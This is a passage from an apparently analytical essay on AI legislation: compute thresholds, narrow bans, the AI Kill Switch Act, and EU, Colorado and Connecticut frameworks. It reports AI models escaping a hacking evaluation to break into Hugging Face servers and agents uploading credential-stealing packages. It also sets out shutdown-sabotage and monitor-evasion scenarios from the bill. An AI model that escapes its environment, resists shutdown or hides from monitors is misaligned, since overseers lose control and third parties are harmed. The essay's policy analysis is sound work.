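The technical part of this argument has held up well, as the growth of inference shows, but the political part is more doubtful. California enacted SB 53 less than three months after the essay, and the law consists largely of the modest transparency duties that Leicht thought few people would champion. The 2023 executive order was in effect also a conditional rule, since no existing system met its threshold. But a president can issue an order without winning votes in a legislature, so the order is only weak evidence against Leicht's claim about credit.

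### Repairing the threshold

Legislators have tried several repairs, most of which add a second test or let somebody revise the first.

| Repair | Problem it addresses | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue test | Small companies that cross the line as training gets cheaper | Coverage of rich laboratories with few sales |
| Training-cost test | Models that are cheap enough for start-ups | A figure that keeps its meaning as prices fall |
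| Rules for companies | Changes in how developers build models | A clear link between the duty and a dangerous model |
| Power to update the number | Technical progress | Certainty, and the legislature's control |

SB 53 uses revenue to identify large developers. Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts, but a company can train a very capable model with investors' money before it sells anything.

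The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tries to deal with this by adding a spending test. A large frontier developer must have had revenues above $50 million over the previous 36 months and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Both conditions must hold, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier. Accountants can apply these tests, but the rule no longer fits in one line because the bill needs a long definition of AI spending, which covers security and evaluation as well as training and applies however the company treats the costs for tax.

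A cost test for each model has similar problems. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have excluded DeepSeek's reported training run, and companies can dispute which salaries, failed experiments and discounted chips count toward the total. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on emergency shutdowns, also uses cost and revenue tests.

Rules for companies don't depend on how a particular model was built. They can cover a developer's distilled models, its inference and the systems it uses only internally. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act goes furthest in this direction, according to Broadband Breakfast. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need congressional approval. A valuation is even simpler to state than a number of operations, but it can change with investors' mood while the company's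 models stay the same. A valuation threshold would also cover valuable companies whose products pose no unusual danger.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are only partly company-based, because a company has to use more than 10^26 operations to train a model before either applies. The FRONTIER Act requires a safety framework only for models above that threshold, so a rich developer could leave out a capable distilled model that falls below it.

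The remaining fix is to let an official change the threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, according to the California Legislature's analysis. So any revision must get past every veto point again.

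The FRONTIER Act lets an under secretary of commerce raise its thresholds but not lower them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) likewise mentions only a power to increase them. The under secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and take into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances make smaller models more capable, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. The industry is presumably less likely to oppose a power that can exempt companies but never add any. But if a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

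The Commission can raise or lower its threshold but had not done so by September 2026. Developers plan training runs months ahead and want to know which duties will apply, so even an official with full power to change the threshold has a reason to wait.

### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept many of these criticisms, but reply that a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. The defenders whom *Beyond Training* reviews say regulators should combine thresholds with capability tests and monitoring after release. The most detailed defence the paper describes proposes a method for updating the EU's threshold, but leaves open how to enforce rules on inference.

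This reply is convincing for models that a threshold covers by mistake, provided the law allows them to be exempted. In the EU, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can argue that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the European Commission agrees, the extra duties end. If the threshold is somewhat too low, a harmless developer then only has to submit a notification and some paperwork.

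Dangerous models below the threshold are harder to deal with, because a filter works only if there is another way to find the models it misses. The European threshold can serve as a first filter because the Commission can designate such a model itself or after an alert from its scientific panel. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no comparable route. Their later tests measure a company's finances, and a model below 10^26 stays outside their definition of a frontier model even if testing shows that it is dangerous.

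Letting American officials designate models would close that gap, but they would need specialists to test models that developers had no duty to report. Officials would also have to judge how dangerous a model is, which legislators wanted to avoid by using a number, and small companies could no longer be sure that they were exempt.

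## Bans and shutdown powers: rules that fit in a sentence

A company can tell from a compute threshold whether a law covers it, but voters can tell little from it about what the law is for. The purpose of a ban or a shutdown power is obvious. Anyone can understand "do not publish forged intimate images" or "keep an off switch" without learning how developers train a model.

Such rules are easiest to support when the harm has an identifiable victim, somebody is clearly to blame, people can picture the remedy, and most companies would pay little or nothing. The table applies these conditions to five kinds of measure.

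| Measure | Victim | Who gets the blame | Remedy | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | People in intimate images | Publishers and slow platforms | Removal within 48 hours | Platforms that host users' content |
| Chatbot rules for children | Children and teenagers | Chatbot companies | Warnings and age checks | Chatbot companies |
| Bans on dismissal by AI alone | Dismissed workers | Employers | A human decision | Employers that automate dismissals |
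| Limits on data centres | Neighbours and electricity customers | Data-centre companies | No new building or grid connection | Data-centre companies, at first |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody in particular | Frontier developers | An off switch | A few very large developers |

Experiments on other proposals support these conditions unevenly. Stories about victims got state legislators' attention in Schiff and Schiff's study, but fact sheets worked about as well. The evidence on cost is better, since Fesenfeld's respondents were more willing to choose climate packages with stricter standards for producers and less willing to choose ones that taxed consumers.

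### Enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act with strong bipartisan support, and it became law on 19 May 2025. Platforms had a year to give victims a way to request removal. When the FTC (2026) began enforcing that duty, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thanked First Lady Melania Trump and said the law would protect the public, "especially children".

Enforcement started quickly. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), on 11 May the FTC reminded at least 15 leading companies of the deadline. It opened a complaints website on 19 May and the next day sent warning letters to a dozen companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude image. The FTC told these companies they could face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Federal prosecutors in New York also announced two arrests.

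The FTC objected that the companies gave victims no way to request the removal of images from their platforms. It did not object to the tools themselves, which the Act does not ban, so a company could apparently answer the complaint by adding a working removal process and keep selling the software. The ban that the EU added to its AI Act in 2026 does apply to the tools.

The removal duty's 48-hour deadline is clear, but platforms must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove identical copies of a reported image, and Orrick notes that this phrase is unclear. A large platform may be able to scan every upload for copies, while a small forum may have nobody to do it. The FTC or a court will have to decide how much the Act requires of each.

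### Short rules with disputed words

*Mapping AI Policy* reports that nearly all US states prohibit intimate deepfakes, and that over half either ban deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require a disclaimer on it. The two kinds of law are about equally easy to state, but courts have blocked the election laws of California and Hawaii as too broad. A court applying a ban on intimate images has to establish what an image depicts and whether the person consented, while a ban on deceptive political videos requires it to separate deception from satire in the middle of an election campaign. The many conditions in the TAKE IT DOWN Act make it longer than its summary, but probably also easier to defend.

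Laws on chatbots and children face a different problem, because the harm is hard to prove. Families have sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides, discouraged users from seeking help and had sexual conversations with minors. The victims attract strong sympathy, and states have begun to legislate. But *Mapping AI Policy* points out that clinical addiction is hard to tell from heavy use, that companies often control the data needed to measure harm, and that many other things affect a young person's mental health. Requiring a warning avoids these difficulties because nobody has to prove that the chatbot caused harm, but it may do little for a lonely teenager who already knows that the chatbot is a machine.

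Any ban on dismissals decided by AI alone, such as California's 2026 ban, has to settle how much a human must contribute. If a manager spends an afternoon approving 200 dismissals recommended by software, at a minute each, a human has formally decided every one. New York City's bias-audit rule has a similar gap, since it exempts many employers who give the software's score no more weight than an interview. A legislature could require the manager to review the evidence independently, but employers would then have to keep records of each review, and the ban would no longer fit in a sentence.

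### Do narrow bills pass more often?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 11.6 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Mapping AI Policy* gives slightly higher totals, which imply a rate of about 12 percent. Neither count sorts the bills by breadth, so they can't show whether narrow bills pass more often.

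A list of enacted laws could easily mislead readers about whether narrow bills are more likely to pass than broad ones, because it omits the bills that failed. Suppose, with an invented split of CCIA's totals, that legislators introduced 1,000 narrow bills and 134 broad ones, and enacted 116 of the narrow and 15 of the broad. Almost nine in ten new laws would be narrow, even though both kinds of bill passed about 11 or 12 percent of the time. Similarly, nearly every state has a law on intimate deepfakes, which shows that one kind of narrow law can pass almost everywhere, but not how many attempts it took or how other narrow bills fared.

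Several cases count against the claim. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it. The narrow AI bills that the House Science Committee approved in the summer of 2026 had still not reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena. The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was as easy to state as any ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. The moratorium was also very broad, since it would have suspended laws on many different harms, and each of those laws had its own defenders.

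Two bills on electricity costs are a closer comparison. The narrow Ratepayer Protection Act stalled in the Senate after passing the House almost unanimously. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a much wider bill, which would change federal permitting and direct the federal energy regulator to protect ratepayers from data centres' costs. The wider bill still faced amendments and a final vote, but it had got further in the Senate than the narrow one.

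Local limits on data centres fit the claim better. According to Crowell & Moring, voters approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in the 2026 midterms. The Texas pause on grid approvals for data centres is just as easy to explain. But ballot measures avoid the committees and chambers where bills usually fail, so their success is weak evidence of how narrow bills fare in a legislature. The count also leaves out the measures that voters rejected.

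Keeping a bill narrow probably helps most when people already agree about the harm, as they did about intimate images. It cannot create that agreement, and busy leaders can deny a bill floor time because it is too small.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the government order them to do so. Two endorsers compared the bill to a car's brakes. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down.

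The Department of Homeland Security would act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop a system from answering requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

CISA would also have to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company might first slow a system down, disable one capability or switch customers to an earlier version. It would publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days, up to three months after the binding rule was due, so companies might have to build the switch before the standards came out.

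A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system's unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

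The casualty and damage figures work as a rule, but the loss-of-control category is closer to a principle because it sets no minimum level of harm and requires somebody to decide what the system's goal was. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models behave as they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). A company could disagree in good faith with CISA about whether a system had pursued its own goal or misread an instruction.

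The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after determining that a covered incident "has occurred" and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then verify.

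This power is narrower than its supporters suggest. Under the text, officials could issue an emergency order only after an incident, although some incidents, such as a system hiding a capability, might come well before any serious damage. Lieu's office describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and one endorser speaks of acting on a "credible risk".

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for breaking the Act's ordinary requirements and $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. A company that earns $500 million a year could lose a year's revenue by defying an emergency order for 25 days. Companies that correct a trivial violation or technical defect within 30 days of discovering it would pay nothing.

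### Which companies and systems the bill covers

A "covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. A "covered entity" is one that operates such technology, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

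Both numbers can exclude powerful systems. In the earlier invented example, renting enough chips for 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. If cloud prices fell by 30 percent, the same computation would cost about $97 million. A system could then drop out of coverage without becoming less capable, unless CISA valued the computation at the prices during training.

The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company selling its first large system is always exempt at launch. Suppose it launches the system in July 2027 and earns $400 million from it by December, then $2 billion in 2028. The company would become a covered entity in January 2029, 18 months after the launch, when a newer system might already have replaced the first.

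For a company with older products, the result depends on what "such technology" means. If the phrase refers to each system separately, every new system starts with no revenue and falls outside the Act at first. If it refers to all of a company's qualifying systems together, a company that already earns enough from them would be a covered entity. Its duties would apply to any "covered technology of such covered entity", including a new system on its first day. This broader reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the wording is ambiguous.

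### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. Its early account was that they had been looking for the test's solutions. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

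The posted draft of Lieu's bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed this breach, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out. The drafters were therefore not responding to the breach, which may explain why their definitions fit it badly, even though Lieu's office said the bill "addresses the problems" the breach caused.

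Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, so the model earned nothing in 2025. The table applies both readings of "such technology" as if the Act had been in force at the time.

| Question | Each system counted separately | All of a company's systems counted together |
|---|---|---|
| Would the Act cover GPT-5.6 Sol? | No, because it had no revenue in 2025 | Probably, if older systems earned enough |
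| Would it cover the prototype? | No, because OpenAI offered it to nobody | Probably, if its computing cost over $100 million |
| Was the breach a covered incident? | Doubtful | Doubtful |

It is doubtful that the breach counts as a covered incident on either reading, because all four kinds of incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the breach would fall outside the law entirely, since it arose in a deliberate evaluation.

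The government could reasonably counter that the models' conduct stopped being a test once they left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still running.

The models' goal could also be disputed. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, writes that the system involved in the breach "was directed to do something, and then did it". If a court accepted that description, the breach might not count as the pursuit of an unintended goal. But OpenAI had told the models to solve hacking problems, not to attack another company.

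Some exclusion for testing is sensible. Testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and if companies had to report each success to the government, they would have a reason to test less. A narrower exclusion could cover only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment. Ordinary red-teaming would still be excluded, but a test that breached another company's servers would fall under the Act.

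Even with this change, an emergency order would probably have come too late to stop the intrusion. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before OpenAI's teams made contact, and OpenAI itself later deactivated the prototype. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A shutdown power is little help until someone recognises such signals. The Act's reporting and record-keeping duties would have been more useful, because investigators would not have had to rely on OpenAI's willingness to share information.

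### A legal order and a working switch

Under the bill, the company rather than officials would carry out the order on its own servers, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, and the government would verify the result afterwards. The bill does not expressly require anyone to test the switch before an emergency.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models after learning that researchers had got around the safeguards on one of them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The company could switch off a hosted service but could not apply the narrower restriction. Companies could have the same difficulty with graduated orders under the Kill Switch Act, because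 disabling one dangerous capability may be much harder than disabling the whole model.

Shutting down a company's servers also doesn't stop copies of a model from running elsewhere. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people can keep running it. The same problem would arise if a system had copied its own weights to an outside machine. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes a concern that future models might become sophisticated enough to bypass a switch. The Act could oblige companies to work on these problems, but fining them would not make a solution possible within 90 days.

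### Who controls the switch

A shutdown power can also do harm when it works as intended. Opponents worry that an administration could use it against a company it dislikes. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points to the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, which Winter and Bullock also regard as an abuse of government power. Foreign customers may worry too. The day before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to play down fears abroad of a US "kill switch" over AI.

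The bill has some protections against misuse. Orders must be proportionate, the secretary must report each one to Congress, and a company can ask a federal appeals court to review it. The internal appeal is weaker. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, the order stays in force during the appeal, and the request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. These terms are reasonable for a runaway system, but a company shut down without justification could lose many of its customers before a court ruled.

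Thierer also argues that regulation could hold back AI as years of approvals held back American commercial drones. The comparison is weak, because the Kill Switch Act would not require approval before a company released anything. His worry that companies may treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety is more plausible, although a company that already has a better shutdown system would gain little by dismantling it.

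### Amending a partial rule

Supporters accept that the bill is incomplete. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, called it a step in the right direction and said more work was needed. Lieu promised a stricter bill covering systems before they are deployed, and by late November he was drafting one on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast. On this view, a law with gaps is still worth passing because it makes one agency responsible for the problem. CISA would receive incident reports, could demand documents and testimony, and would learn which parts of the law failed, so Congress could consult it when amending the Act.

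The bill supports this argument for some gaps but not others. CISA would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking national security capabilities into account. It could probably use this power to settle how the revenue test applies to new systems, without another vote in Congress. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act give officials less freedom to widen coverage. But CISA would have no express power to change the definition of a "covered incident", which contains the testing exclusion, so Congress would have to fix that gap.

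CISA would also need people who understand frontier models, but the bill authorises no additional money to hire them. A weak first law could make a stronger one harder to pass if legislators who had voted for an off switch felt they had dealt with the issue.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, despite having sponsors in both parties and 86 percent support in the poll. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends. If it lapses, he could narrow the testing exclusion before reintroducing the bill.

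## Broad frameworks before and after they become law

The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover hiring software, companion chatbots or facial recognition. A broad framework covers many such uses in one statute. Such a law can't be summed up in a sentence, but the European Union, South Korea, Colorado and Connecticut have all enacted one. The EU and Colorado found it harder to put their laws into effect than to pass them.

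### Winning a majority

A broad bill gives its sponsors more provisions to trade for support. The draft Great American AI Act had four titles, which Hendrix lists as frontier AI governance; the workforce; cybersecurity; and research, development and international cooperation. Obernolte and Trahan invited comments from workers, researchers, start-ups, frontier labs, educators, civil society and state leaders, and the draft had provisions written with nearly all of these groups in mind.

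The EU's negotiators made trades too. The European Parliament wanted to stop police using live facial recognition in public places, while national governments wanted to keep it for serious cases. The AI Act bans it, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

Sponsors can also put off questions that divide their supporters, as Colorado's did by requiring "reasonable care". The AI Act likewise requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but leaves open how many mistakes a tool that screens job applicants may make.

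### The AI Act's tiers and its rules for models

The AI Act regulates most AI according to what people use it for. It imposes heavy duties for software that ranks job applicants, but almost none for similar software that sorts holiday photographs.

| Tier | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, harmful manipulation | Ban |
| High risk | Hiring, credit and policing software; safety components of lifts | Risk management, data checks, documentation, human oversight |
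| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure or labelling |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Almost no duties |

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Its use can be on a list of sensitive uses, which according to the National Law Review includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The system can also be part of a product that already falls under EU safety law, such as a medical device.

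This scheme suits systems with an intended purpose, so after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models. Providers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model has systemic risk, which the law presumes above the 10^25 threshold, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

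### Standards that arrived late

For high-risk systems, the Act sets the aims and leaves most of the engineering to technical standards, which the European Commission asks Europe's standards bodies to write. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's official journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the corresponding duty. Using a standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't use one has to prove compliance some other way.

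Under this arrangement, Parliament did not have to vote on error rates and test methods. But companies would learn what the law required of them only after engineers had agreed on the standards, which took longer than planned. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, attribute a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to the late standards and to national governments' delays in setting up supervisory authorities and the system for checking products before sale.

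Lobbying may also have contributed. The Stimson Center attributes part of the Commission's delay in producing standards and rules to pressure from technology companies, which argued that the Act would hamper innovation and investment. In June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was already suggesting that parts of the Act might have to be postponed.

These explanations are hard to separate because a company that wants to avoid a duty altogether and one that sincerely cannot tell how to comply will both ask for more time. By 2026 it was true that companies could not tell how to comply, whatever their motive for saying so. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reports that Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer, considered the original deadline of August 2026 practically impossible to meet.

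### The Omnibus of July 2026

The Omnibus changed the timetable when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

| Provision | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |
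| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice between enforcing vague duties and postponing them.

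Postponement also permanently exempts some products. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A vendor that first sells a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 can therefore still sell that version in 2029. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from its first day on the market.

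The Omnibus narrowed the Act as well as delaying it. AI in a product is high-risk if it serves as a safety component, and according to the recitals, the old definition of that term risked covering more systems than the danger justified. Under the new text, a component has a "safety function" if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks, so software meant only for convenience or better performance doesn't have one. A component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The Omnibus also simplifies paperwork for smaller companies, and according to The Decoder, some of this relief extends to firms with up to 750 employees and revenue of €150 million.

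Machinery makers won a larger concession. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to their products, and the Commission has to write corresponding safety requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* says this followed lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and by the manufacturers Siemens and ASML. A wiki is a weak source for who influenced whom, but the pattern is plausible. Manufacturers had little reason to fight a general law about trustworthy AI in 2021, but by 2026 they faced a second set of safety checks on their own products.

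### Why the delay and the bans came together

The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Providers had about four months to prepare. Companies with high-risk systems will have had more than three years from the Act's entry into force in August 2024, and makers of regulated products will have had four years.

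In a single vote on the Omnibus, legislators postponed a set of detailed duties and introduced two bans that are easy to understand. This supports the claim that simple rules can start sooner. It is weaker evidence that legislators dislike complexity, because the duties and the bans also differed in subject and in the institutions they needed. High-risk systems need standards, risk-management procedures and, for some products, accredited assessors before sale, whereas enforcement of a ban can start with a regulator and a complaint.

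The bans are not simple in their legal detail either. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. The recitals exclude cartoonish bodies, medical images made with consent, and edits that merely brighten an existing picture. A user breaks the ban only by deliberately generating the forbidden material. The separate ban on child sexual abuse material allows for police investigations and for testers who check whether a system will produce it.

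The bans require "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which the recitals explain only in general terms. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or make it sufficiently less likely. This is about as open as the Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy. Legislators accepted an open principle without a finished standard when the harm was obvious, but decided that companies could not be expected to work with such a principle across the whole range of high-risk systems.

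The bans may also have made the delay easier to defend. Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, but welcomed the ban on nudification. Several groups to their right complained that the simplification did not go far enough. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), put the ban in the headline beside the simplification measures.

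The final vote did not depend on this trade, since the package would still have passed by 423 to 231 if every member who abstained had voted against it. The bans probably mattered more in the earlier talks between Parliament and the national governments. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the nudification ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

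Support for the Act itself is harder to infer from these figures. Abstentions rose from 49 in 2024 to 174 in 2026, but Europe had elected a new Parliament in between, and the 2026 vote was on changes to the law. Some members abstained because they wanted a weaker Act than the package offered.

### Did the reporting duty cover the 2026 agent incidents?

A model provider's duty to report serious incidents shows what can happen when legislators extend a broad law to something they had not foreseen. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from a legal research institute, explains that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems. Legislators reused the definition for models without adapting it. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

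- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A literal reading of this probably excludes the Hugging Face breach. Nobody was hurt, the company is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious violation of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, and in this part of the Act "property" appears to mean physical objects.

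The Commission reads the duty more widely. Its guidelines treat a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model as a serious incident, and give as an example "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model's weights leave a secure environment. LawAI argues that the word "self" shows that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also requires a report when a model's involvement leads directly or indirectly to such a breach. On this reading the duty covered the attack, although neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. The argument is persuasive, since regulators need to hear about a model that breaks into another company even if it causes no physical damage.

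Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI's internal prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, when the incident was already under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a proper report therefore had to describe the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report anything.

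OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, about the Hugging Face breach. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents uploaded hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials, to RubyGems, a public software library. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. One report out of three known incidents is poor evidence that the reporting duty works, particularly as OpenAI also disclosed that incident publicly. All three began before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers.

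LawAI recommends that the AI Office confirm in its guidelines that attacks by a model count as reportable incidents, and clarify whether near misses do too. It would also extend reporting to internal models whose actions have a substantial impact in the EU, though it is unsure that the Act allows this. Another option is to promise lenient treatment to companies that report everything. One advantage of having a general duty already in law is that the guidelines can be made clearer without a new vote in Parliament. Until they change, a company that prefers the narrow reading can choose not to report an incident and argue later that it had nothing to report.

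### Colorado's postponement and Connecticut's signature

Colorado's AI Act covers systems that play a substantial part in "consequential" decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. Developers and deployers must use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers must also assess each system's impact, tell people when it contributes to a decision, and give them a way to appeal a refusal.

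Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 but published his reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They tried in spring 2025 but could not agree. In a special session that August, they changed only the effective date, moving it to 30 June 2026, so at the end of 2025, some 19 months after the signing, no company yet had to comply.

Colorado's delays came from legislators' disagreement about who should be responsible when a developer sells a system and an employer uses it, rather than from slow standards bodies, as in Europe. The phrase "reasonable care" had let them pass the law without settling that question. Each side found another few months' delay easier to accept than the other side's answer. Postponement also preserved the law for its supporters, who might have lost it in a repeal vote.

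Industry cannot always stop a broad bill. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5 despite opposition from the trade group CCIA. Earlier versions had passed the state Senate in 2024 and 2025 but died in the House, with Lamont opposed. CCIA testified against SB 5 at a committee hearing on 4 March 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast, it asked Lamont on 7 May to veto the bill, warning that it risked creating "a fragmented regulatory environment".

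CCIA warned about states having different laws, an objection that would apply equally to 50 short bans that differed from one another. The signing therefore shows that a broad law can pass despite organised opposition, but it is weak evidence on whether complexity was the issue. Colorado's governor also signed a broad law, so the harder test for Connecticut will come when companies have to comply.

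### Other countries

Four other governments have handled breadth differently.

| Country | Approach | Who settles the details | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Five principles, no general AI statute | Existing regulators | In use since 2023 |
| Canada | Framework bill | Government regulations | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| China | A series of narrower rules | National agencies | In force, with additions |
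| South Korea | Framework statute | Presidential decree and guidelines | In force since January 2026 |

British ministers avoided most veto points by issuing principles in a policy paper, which needed no vote in Parliament. However, regulators gained no new powers. A financial regulator can apply "fairness" to a bank's lending software because it already supervises banks, but other harms may fall in a gap between two regulators' remits.

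Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act shows that postponing hard questions can lose a bill support as well as win it. The bill, introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy package, would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left the government to define them later. Critics objected that members of Parliament were asked to approve a law without knowing whom it covered. The minister responsible then proposed a list of high-impact uses, which gave opponents something specific to oppose. The bill died when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025. The suspension was unrelated to AI, but the bill had by then been pending for two and a half years.

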